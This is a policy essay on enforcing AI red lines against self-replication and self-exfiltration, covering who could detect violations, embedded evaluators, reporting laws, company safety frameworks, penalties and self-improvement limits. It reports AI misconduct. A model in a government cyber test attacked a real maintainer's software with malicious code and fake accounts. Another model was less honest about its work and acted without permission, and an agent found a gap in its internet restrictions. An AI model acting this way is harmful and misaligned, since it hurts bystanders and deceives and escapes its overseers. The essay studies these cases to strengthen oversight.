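The announcements also differed more than they seemed to. The Fudan team supplied the login details in 2025, while Palisade's agents had to gain access on their own, so critics who dismissed the first result because of that help could not dismiss the second for the same reason. But the difference is described in the methods sections, which few of the people who would have to enforce a red line are likely to read.

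## Detecting violations outside the laboratory

Researchers who test a model in a laboratory know what they told it to do and control every computer it can reach. Outside the laboratory, a copy could start running on any of millions of computers, and somebody would have to notice it and then establish that it was unauthorized.

An edited child is also hard to recognise without a DNA test or an announcement like He Jiankui's. But the child carries the evidence for life, so a laboratory could test for the edit twenty years later, whereas someone can delete a copied model in seconds. A copied model is easier to identify in one respect, because an investigator who obtains a suspicious weights file can compare it directly with the original.

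### Who could see a violation, and when

Five kinds of observer might detect a violation of the revised rules, under which unpublished weights and running copies must stay on registered computers:

| Observer | Self-exfiltration | Self-replication | Earliest it could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can see weights leaving its own systems | Can see copies on its own servers, but few elsewhere | During the act |
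| Embedded evaluator (an outsider working inside the developer) | Can read the developer's records and question its staff | The same, for copies inside the company | Usually weeks or months later |
| Cloud provider | Can see a customer receive a large file, but seldom knows what it is | Can see a customer use more computers, but not who decided to | During the act |
| Regulator | Depends on reports and inspections | Depends on reports and inspections | After a report |
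| Foreign government | Depends on intelligence, treaty inspectors or the press | Depends on the same sources | Last, if at all |

The developer is best placed to detect self-exfiltration because the weights start out on its own systems. Once they have left, the company hosting the copy is the next that could notice, but the copy looks like any other customer's program. With self-replication, a business that runs agents on rented servers may be the only party that knows how many copies it meant to allow. A cloud provider that could consult the register could at least compare the number listed there with the number the customer is running.

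More observers help only if they have separate sources of information. Suppose the developer notices 80 per cent of violations. An evaluator who independently notices half of all violations would raise the share detected to 90 per cent (1 − 0.2 × 0.5). If the evaluator only reads the developer's own records, the share may stay at 80 per cent.

Those records are incomplete. In March 2026 a member of the non-profit METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found some. A developer that reports no violations may be right, but its monitoring may also have missed them.

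### Models that anyone can download

The exfiltration rule does not cover models with published weights, since anyone may already copy those. Once the weights are published, the developer, otherwise the best-placed observer, no longer runs the copies and often does not know who does. An evaluator in the developer's offices would learn nothing about them either.

The replication rule still applies to downloadable models but is much harder to enforce. An unauthorised copy looks just like one a student installed for a course, and the computer may have no record of who started it.

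Suppose 100,000 people run a downloadable model legitimately, and another 100 copies have started without permission. Suppose also that an inspector has a check that catches 99 per cent of the unauthorised copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. The check would flag 99 unauthorised copies and 1,000 legitimate ones, so only

99 ÷ 1,099 ≈ 9 per cent

of the flagged copies would be violations. An inspector who finds an unpublished model on an unregistered computer has no such difficulty. Something has gone wrong, although the culprit may be a human thief.

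National borders make violations harder to detect. When Palisade's researchers let a downloadable model spread through four computers, each computer was in a different country. A regulator in any of those countries would have seen, at most, one computer running a popular free model. The owner of a computer that a copy broke into might notice and complain, but nobody would have an obvious reason to complain about a copy running on a server that somebody had paid for.

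### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development and a misaligned model might start an unauthorised deployment inside the company long before customers could use the model. A ban on self-replication would forbid such a deployment.

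METR tried a limited form of inside access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

On 15 October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

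*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), in Japanese, gives a fuller account of the terms. METR's team does not receive customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of the models' architecture. The lack of customer data matters most for detecting violations. The team would have a fair chance of learning about a model's attempt to leave Anthropic's own systems, but if a customer's agent made forty unregistered copies of itself, the evidence would probably be in data the team does not receive.

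A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on narrower terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

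| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company may remove from reports | Material in preset categories; Anthropic decides what falls in them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
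| What the evaluator may still disclose | What access it really had | How the removals affected its conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model had tried to exfiltrate its weights, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, so somebody outside management would know. The lack of public reporting still matters, because the exfiltration rule protects unpublished weights, and a company's unreleased models are often its most capable.

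Apollo Research's work comes closest to checking for red-line violations, because it includes asking whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a model once tried to copy its weights. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to describe such limits essential.

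Apollo has already needed that right. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

Inside access can still change an evaluator's mind. In October, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, which it did not use. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards. The unpublished version described past incidents and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded to them. According to 春夏冬, reading it persuaded METR that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

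Readers have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to give their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. That assessment concerned the speed of research. A report of a red-line violation with similar redactions would be harder to accept, because the company might dispute it and outsiders could not examine the evidence.

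### What companies have to report

Evaluators work in these companies by invitation, but some governments require developers to report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Union does this. Under the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay" or face fines. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does for companies that sign it. The code lists self-exfiltration of weights as a reportable breach and gives signatories five days to report it after they learn of it. It is one of the few official texts that mention this red line.

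Under California's Senate Bill 53, the law with the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. As enacted in 2025, the law counts the exfiltration of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a model escaped and hurt nobody, its developer might still have to report it under a provision covering models that deceive their developers to get round controls. But that provision requires evidence that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company could dispute whether it did.

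Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither of the two regimes requires developers to report near misses. Neither regime combines related incidents that are each too small to report. Under the revised exfiltration rule, even a blocked attempt to send out weights is a violation, so a regulator enforcing that rule would need a wider reporting duty than either regime provides.

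Reporting duties also depend on the developer noticing the incident. A regulator can fine a company for staying silent, but that does little about violations the company's monitoring missed.

### Bans that nobody is assigned to watch

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models. By August 2026 they had counted 127 prohibitions in laws, guidelines and bills, and 56 per cent of these contained nothing about who would notice a breach.

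About 56 of the 127 prohibitions include some way of detecting a violation. More than half of those 56 rely on the regulated company to monitor itself, and 30 per cent do not name the body responsible. Only 14 per cent, or about eight prohibitions, identify a monitor other than the regulated company, which is 6 per cent of the 127.

A red line requires an absolute ban, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans in the study specify no means of detection, compared with about half of the other prohibitions. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or concern for reputation. Conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

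A law can work without naming anyone to watch for violations. The law against theft does not specify who should notice a missing bicycle, because the owner will. The study also records only what the texts provide for, so some authorities may be doing more than their rules require. But when a model copies itself to a rented server, it takes nothing that anyone will miss, so complaints are a poor way to detect the violation. A ban on self-replication therefore needs a named observer more than a ban on theft does.

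Governments have created bodies that could do some of this monitoring. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models, but only those that companies choose to submit. None of the dedicated AI regulators in the study, including the European AI Office, has an explicit duty to monitor compliance with a prohibition.

### What a foreign government could verify

Even a friendly government sees little of a foreign developer's evidence. In November 2026 a British House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on AI research. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish operations, refused on 4 December to provide the full report or the missing information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If the committee cannot see the evidence, the Chinese government could hardly expect to, and American officials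 would learn no more from a Chinese developer.

A treaty between rivals would therefore need its own way to verify compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

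Inspectors would check compliance by watching the thousands of specialised chips that large training runs need. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones as factories made them, and monitor what owners used them for. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of data-centre chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find undeclared chips.

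Counting chips makes sense because they are expensive and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues admit that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the political will does not yet exist, and that better AI methods could make the system less effective.

The scheme would help only indirectly with self-replication and self-exfiltration. The monitoring would first establish whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. A model that has copied itself to another computer is an existing model, and the treaty would generally permit running it. The 16-chip limit would leave a very large escaped model with fewer places to run. But the most successful self-replicating model in Palisade's tests needed only one data-centre chip, so a dozen copies could run outside the monitored facilities without breaking the limit.

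### When a test reaches a real target

When a Claude model misbehaved in one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, the institute had much better information than a treaty inspector would have. In July 2026, the institute was testing the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

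The institute had set up the test and could examine what the model did, yet it is still hard to say whether the model crossed a red line. Submitting malicious code is not copying weights, so the bans on self-replication and self-exfiltration do not cover it. The ban on breaking into computers is more relevant, but whether it applies would depend on whether it includes attempts.

Anthropic could fairly point out that ordinary customers do not get the model with those safeguards off, so the test cannot show how often the normal product would behave this way. A model in a hacking test may also treat everything it encounters as part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario to check this. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often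 called such an attack harmful when asked separately.

This weakens the excuse considerably, but a model may not believe what its testers tell it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic did not treat the test conditions as a full defence, and its paper *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

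A ban on acts could settle the matter more simply if testers had to list the permitted targets beforehand. An attack on anything else would be a violation, whether the safeguards were on or off. California's reporting law instead exempts a model's deception of its developer if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Such an exemption is reasonable when the target is a decoy, but would be much less so for an attack on a stranger's software, because the stranger has not agreed to take part in a test. The project's maintainer could see the code and the accounts, but could hardly have told from them that the attacker was an AI system or that a government institute was testing it.

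## Deciding who may change the line and what follows a crossing

Proving a violation achieves little if the company responsible can rewrite the rule, or if nothing happens afterwards. A company that finds a limit inconvenient can obey it, break it or get it changed, and if it cares only about money it will choose whichever is cheapest. Let K be the cost of obeying, C the cost of getting the limit changed, p the chance that somebody detects a violation, and F the penalty. The company obeys only if

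K < C and K < p × F.

Suppose obeying a limit would cost a company $2 billion in lost sales, and the expected penalty for breaking it is $3 billion. If executives can amend the limit and lose only $50 million from bad publicity, they will. Doubling the penalty would make no difference, because amending the limit avoids it.

### Who may change it

| Who can change the limit | What a change takes | How the limit is likely to fail |
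|---|---|---|
| The company | A decision by its executives | They loosen it when a product depends on it |
| A regulator | A consultation and a published decision | Officials grant one exception after another |
| A legislature | A majority vote | It corrects mistakes slowly, and a new majority can repeal it |
| The parties to a treaty | Agreement among most or all of them | A state that cannot get a change withdraws |

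A company can easily change its own limit. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, nobody outside the company has a veto. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

How easily a limit can be loosened depends on who may change it. A scientific society could relax its own guidelines on the 14-day limit for embryo research, while only Parliament could change the limit in British law. But a limit that is hard to loosen is usually also hard to repair. If developers copied a model in a way the legal definition of a copy didn't cover, a regulator might close the gap in weeks, while the parties to a treaty might need years.

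Making the line easier to tighten than to loosen would help. A regulator could tighten it on its own, while loosening it would take a vote of the legislature and would not apply to any model already in training. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI itself asks governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. But companies would fight harder against a rule they could not easily undo, and a careful regulator might hesitate to tighten it.

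Some company policies now overlap with legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how it meets Californian and European requirements, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The company can drop those practices without breaking any law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and justify changes to their safety frameworks, which makes the changes visible but doesn't make them hard to make.

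Whoever interprets a limit can also change it without rewording it. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts said OpenAI then failed to add the required protection against a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that this protection was necessary only when the hacking ability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. The framework uses those words in the column describing the risk, but the column listing the safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, but an independent body would have been a better judge of it.

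Whoever chooses the test has similar power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European code of practice requires "state of the art" methods for modelling risk but doesn't define them, and that experts disagree on what they are. A developer that picks an insensitive method can appear to be below a threshold that a better method would show it had passed.

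### What the companies promised about replication

OpenAI's first framework, adopted in December 2023, limited the deployment or development of models according to their level of risk, as summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Self-replication belonged to a category called "Model Autonomy", and the company had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025).

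In April 2025 OpenAI split that category. Self-improvement kept its thresholds, but "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became a "research category", which OpenAI would study without setting a level at which it had to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI said the threat models, or accounts of how the ability would lead to severe harm, were "not yet sufficiently mature". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

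Under the framework, OpenAI would respond to dangerous replication by making it a tracked category again. It would therefore start drawing the line only after it had found the danger. The public could easily have mistaken the change for a new protection, because Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company was "adding new categories" for models that could self-replicate.

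Anthropic and Google DeepMind both replaced their thresholds for self-replication. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate. In October 2024 the company replaced that trigger with a checkpoint based on software engineering tasks. A model that reached it would get more testing but would not automatically require stricter safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for models that could obtain resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version replaced it with a check for models that could reason well enough to get round human oversight.

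All three companies also left room to change their safeguards in response to rivals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must then say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that its precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

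OpenAI's conditions are better than none, but they let the company lower its safeguards almost to the level of its least careful competitor. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and a rival released a dangerous model at 30, a company at 80 could drop to 31. Other companies with the same clause could follow, and each could truthfully say that its own change had added little to the total risk.

The case for such clauses is that if a company stops alone, it may only lose its market to a less careful one. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. That is a good argument for a law or treaty that binds everyone, and a reason not to call a company's own threshold a red line, since a red line has no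 exception for what rivals do.

### Learning from evidence, or moving the limit as it comes near

A charitable reading of these changes is that the companies learned something. Pan and colleagues had found that even some small models could copy themselves when told to. An early threshold based on that skill would have required heavy safeguards for models that posed little danger. OpenAI's framework also still covers much of the worrying kind of replication, because a model that spreads by breaking into well-defended computers may cross the cybersecurity threshold.

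On the harsher reading, the companies moved the limit because their models were about to reach it. OpenAI downgraded replication in April 2025, a month after Pan and colleagues reported those results. If the old threshold had merely been too low, the company could have set a higher one, for example at a model that can earn money, rent servers and keep itself running after its operator tries to stop it, but it did not. OpenAI could also keep giving "not yet sufficiently mature" as a reason indefinitely, because it decides how much work to put into the threat models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called it a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", particularly for autonomous replication.

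Learning explains well why the companies gave up their early replication thresholds, but not why OpenAI set no higher threshold in their place. The harsher reading is a more convincing explanation of that choice.

OpenAI's cybersecurity limit came under the same pressure in the summer of 2026. The 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of any model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

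On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

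OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring safeguards added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work they covered. It also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets placed around a very hard hacking task. Without its production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never tried.

On the other hand, the company wrote the missing standard while a valuable model was held up for lack of it, and then decided that the model met it. Smaller-scale work continued during that time, although the framework used the word "halt". OpenAI could answer that the framework required a halt only until the company had specified the safeguards, which took about three weeks. There would be little to argue about if OpenAI had published the standard in 2025, before anyone knew which model would have to meet it.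 According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, by mid-August OpenAI regarded its original framework as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own and was promising another revision.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because of its own test results. According to *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It also sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and used outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

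Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and keeping it from being so "lazy" that it stops at the first obstacle. The new model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

This is evidence that a company can hold its own limit when doing so is awkward. OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it had launched products in earlier years, opened the next day. A week before, the company had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot.

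OpenAI's decision is much weaker evidence that a company would hold a red line. OpenAI had an older model to go on selling, one that was more honest than its replacement, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision set it back a month or two. A harder test would be a model that was far better than anything its rivals had, with no successor expected soon. The bar was also a matter of judgement. If the executives had decided that the same results were just good enough, no outsider could have shown that they had broken a rule. The decision was also about a public release, whereas a ban on self-exfiltration has to hold inside the company from the moment a model can act.

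Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The case supports that view because the decision, though probably right, depended on who was in charge at the time.

### Choosing the response in advance

If officials or executives wait until after a violation to decide how to respond, their decision will reflect how much they need the violator at the time. It is better to settle beforehand what triggers the response, what it consists of and how it ends.

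If the response to a crossing is automatic, people have no time to make excuses first. OpenAI now trains models without internet access, and its systems stop the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026, in Japanese). The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The danger of automatic stops is false alarms. If a company ran 2,000 jobs a day and the monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent, it would stop 20 harmless jobs daily, and the engineers would soon ask for a less sensitive monitor.

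A discretionary response avoids that, but the people who decide may always find a reason to wait. In August OpenAI described a compromise for its most serious alerts: staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rightly puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. But OpenAI also allowed up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so an hour could pass before the work stops. The model in Palisade's experiment needed only about 54 minutes for each new machine. The stop for self-exfiltration should therefore be automatic, and people should exercise judgement only when somebody asks to restart.

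Once the immediate danger is over, a regulator can fine the company or make it pause. A company may accept a fine as the price of crossing the line whenever the gain is larger. A pause takes away the gain and prevents a repeat while investigators work. But it also hurts customers, so a regulator may hesitate to impose it on a widely used model. A ban on releasing the *next* model would be easier to impose, since nobody depends on that model yet.

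How the pause ends matters as much as how it starts. A fixed end date is clear, but the company can just wait, and people may come to see the date as permission to proceed, as some did with the proposed five-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. Stated conditions require the company to fix something, but they also give it a target, and somebody has to decide when the company has met them. If the company decides, the pause will probably be short. The best arrangement is to publish the conditions before any violation, have an outside body judge whether the company has met them, and not allow a restart by default if that body fails to decide. This last rule could delay a harmless project if the body is slow, so the body would need enough staff and a duty to explain delays.

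### What a penalty would have to be

The simplest theory of deterrence compares the gain from a violation with the expected penalty. Suppose that crossing a line would earn a company $2 billion and that there is a 20 per cent chance of detection. The penalty F has to satisfy

0.2 × F > $2 billion, so F > $10 billion.

A penalty above $2.5 billion would be enough if the chance of detection were 80 per cent, but it would have to exceed $40 billion if the chance were 5 per cent. Better monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the necessary penalty, and it is easier to defend in court than a larger penalty. If the regulator penalises only half of the violations it detects, the necessary penalty doubles.

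Existing fines are far below these sums. As enacted in 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost is at most $200,000, against a gain of $2 billion. Bad publicity, lawsuits and staff departures could add much more, but a company can often limit those by disputing what happened.

The calculation also assumes that a court or regulator could still collect the penalty after a crossing, but an escaped model might do too much damage for that. Let q be the chance that a crossing ends this way. The company then expects to pay only 0.2 × (1 − q) × F. If q is 10 per cent, the necessary penalty rises from $10 billion to about $11.1 billion.

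It is not small in practice, because the deterrent now depends entirely on punishing crossings that turned out to be harmless. No one can fine a company after the disaster, so the regulator has to fine companies $11.1 billion when their models escaped and did nothing. Few governments would do that, because the company's lawyers would point out that nobody was hurt, and the risk would look small in hindsight. If the company expects the regulator to give way, the penalty on paper will not deter it.

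A company would suffer in the disaster too, but its own losses don't give it enough reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion hopes to gain $2 billion from a crossing that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it and causing $50 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $50 billion, but the company's is $1 billion, which is less than it hopes to gain. If the company also believes that a rival will cross the line anyway, it may think its own restraint would save nobody.

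Deterrence normally works by making violations rare, which is enough for most laws. But if developers are tempted to cross a line 20 times a year and the threat of punishment stops them 99 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one crossing is still 18 per cent a year (1 − 0.99^20). That would be an excellent record for a law against fraud, but the risk is far too high when the harm can't be reversed.

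The penalties therefore have to apply to earlier steps, while the enforcer can still act, such as running a model on an unregistered computer, switching off a monitor, or failing to report an attempt that the safeguards blocked. These violations are more frequent and easier to prove than an escape, and a regulator can punish them without arguing about a catastrophe that did not happen. A regulator could also require a large deposit before training starts, in case the company is too poor to pay a fine afterwards. None of this deters the AI system itself, which has no money to lose, so the barriers that stop weights from leaving have to work even when every threat against the company has failed.

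## Judging other candidate red lines by the same tests

A ban on self-exfiltration is unusually easy to define, because a model's weights have either left the developer's computers or they haven't. Many other proposed red lines concern things that happen by degrees, in secret or in the middle of an ordinary conversation. They include limits on recursive self-improvement, breaking into computers, helping with weapons of mass destruction, pretending to be human, and AI control of nuclear launch. Many campaigners consider recursive self-improvement the most urgent of these, but it is also the hardest to define.

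### The demand to limit self-improvement

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

In 2026 AI companies themselves began to warn about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicted that it might come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Fortune (2026) reported that in July staff from several companies asked the American government to support international tools to "pace" AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should take the time they need for safeguards, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Volker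 Türk, the UN human rights chief, welcomed this but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026).

On 24 September, campaigners called on governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely", their first demand in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). AI Safety Connect wrote the statement with the two non-profits behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which had endorsed no particular line a year earlier.

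The signatories object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify, but they do not say what the threshold should be. Building on the companies' limits would be quick, but companies have already rewritten several as their models approached them. The signatories' other demands would be useful wherever governments set the threshold. They include an authority whose requirements also cover models used only inside a company, and auditors who choose their own tests.

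The words "until it can be done safely" have the same weakness as the safety-based moratorium on heritable gene editing, because they don't settle who decides when it is safe. Brakel similarly says the limit should last until researchers have done the work to make self-improvement safe. The companies would do much of that research and would have an interest in announcing that it was finished.

### A gradual change with no obvious threshold

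Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said in June that this had not happened yet. A red line based on that definition might read:

"No AI system may design and train its own successor without human direction."

It is hard to decide what counts as direction. Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Nobody could name a day in those fifteen months when AI development became a different kind of activity. Engineers went from writing code to reviewing it, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes as well.

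An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is a good borderline case. A team of Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured success as the share of a performance gap that the supervision closed. Two people working for about a week closed 23 per cent of it. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so this was not a system building its successor. But if the agents had designed a successor this way, a company and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether people had directed the work or only requested it.

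A simple formula shows why no percentage of automation makes a natural limit. Let h be the share of research work that people still do, counted in the hours it would take them. Even if AI systems did everything else instantly, research could go at most

1 / h

times as fast as before. If people do 20 per cent of the work, the maximum is 5 times. At 10 per cent it is 10 times, at 5 per cent 20 times, and at 1 per cent 100 times. Real research would be slower, because experiments also need computing power. But the maximum doubles each time the human share halves, and no point on the way stands out.

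On the scale from no AI help to no human involvement, only the two ends stand out, as "no gas" did for the armies Schelling described. Companies started using AI help years ago, and a ban that began at no human involvement would apply only once people had already lost control of the process.

Measuring the effect of AI help does not solve the problem either. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI had multiplied their output by about four, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR measured progress instead of output. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI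 help with writing code accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI added 0.8 of the difference. Without it the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast.

Suppose a law barred companies from letting AI more than triple their speed. Anthropic would violate it if the regulator counted lines of code, would probably violate it if the regulator asked the staff, and would be well within it if the regulator used METR's estimate, to which METR attached "substantial uncertainty".

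Even the word "self" is unclear, as Salvaggio points out. A model that writes training code for a different model is not, strictly speaking, improving itself, yet most of the feared acceleration would happen this way. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which set-ups need stronger safeguards. The second question is probably easier to answer, since a regulator can be stricter with an agent that can start training runs than with one that only suggests code, without deciding whether either is "recursive".

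### Why researchers disagree about a red line

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Some were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and others came from universities, non-profits and the rest of the technology industry. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews the researchers worried that automation would amplify other dangers, and in 17 that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

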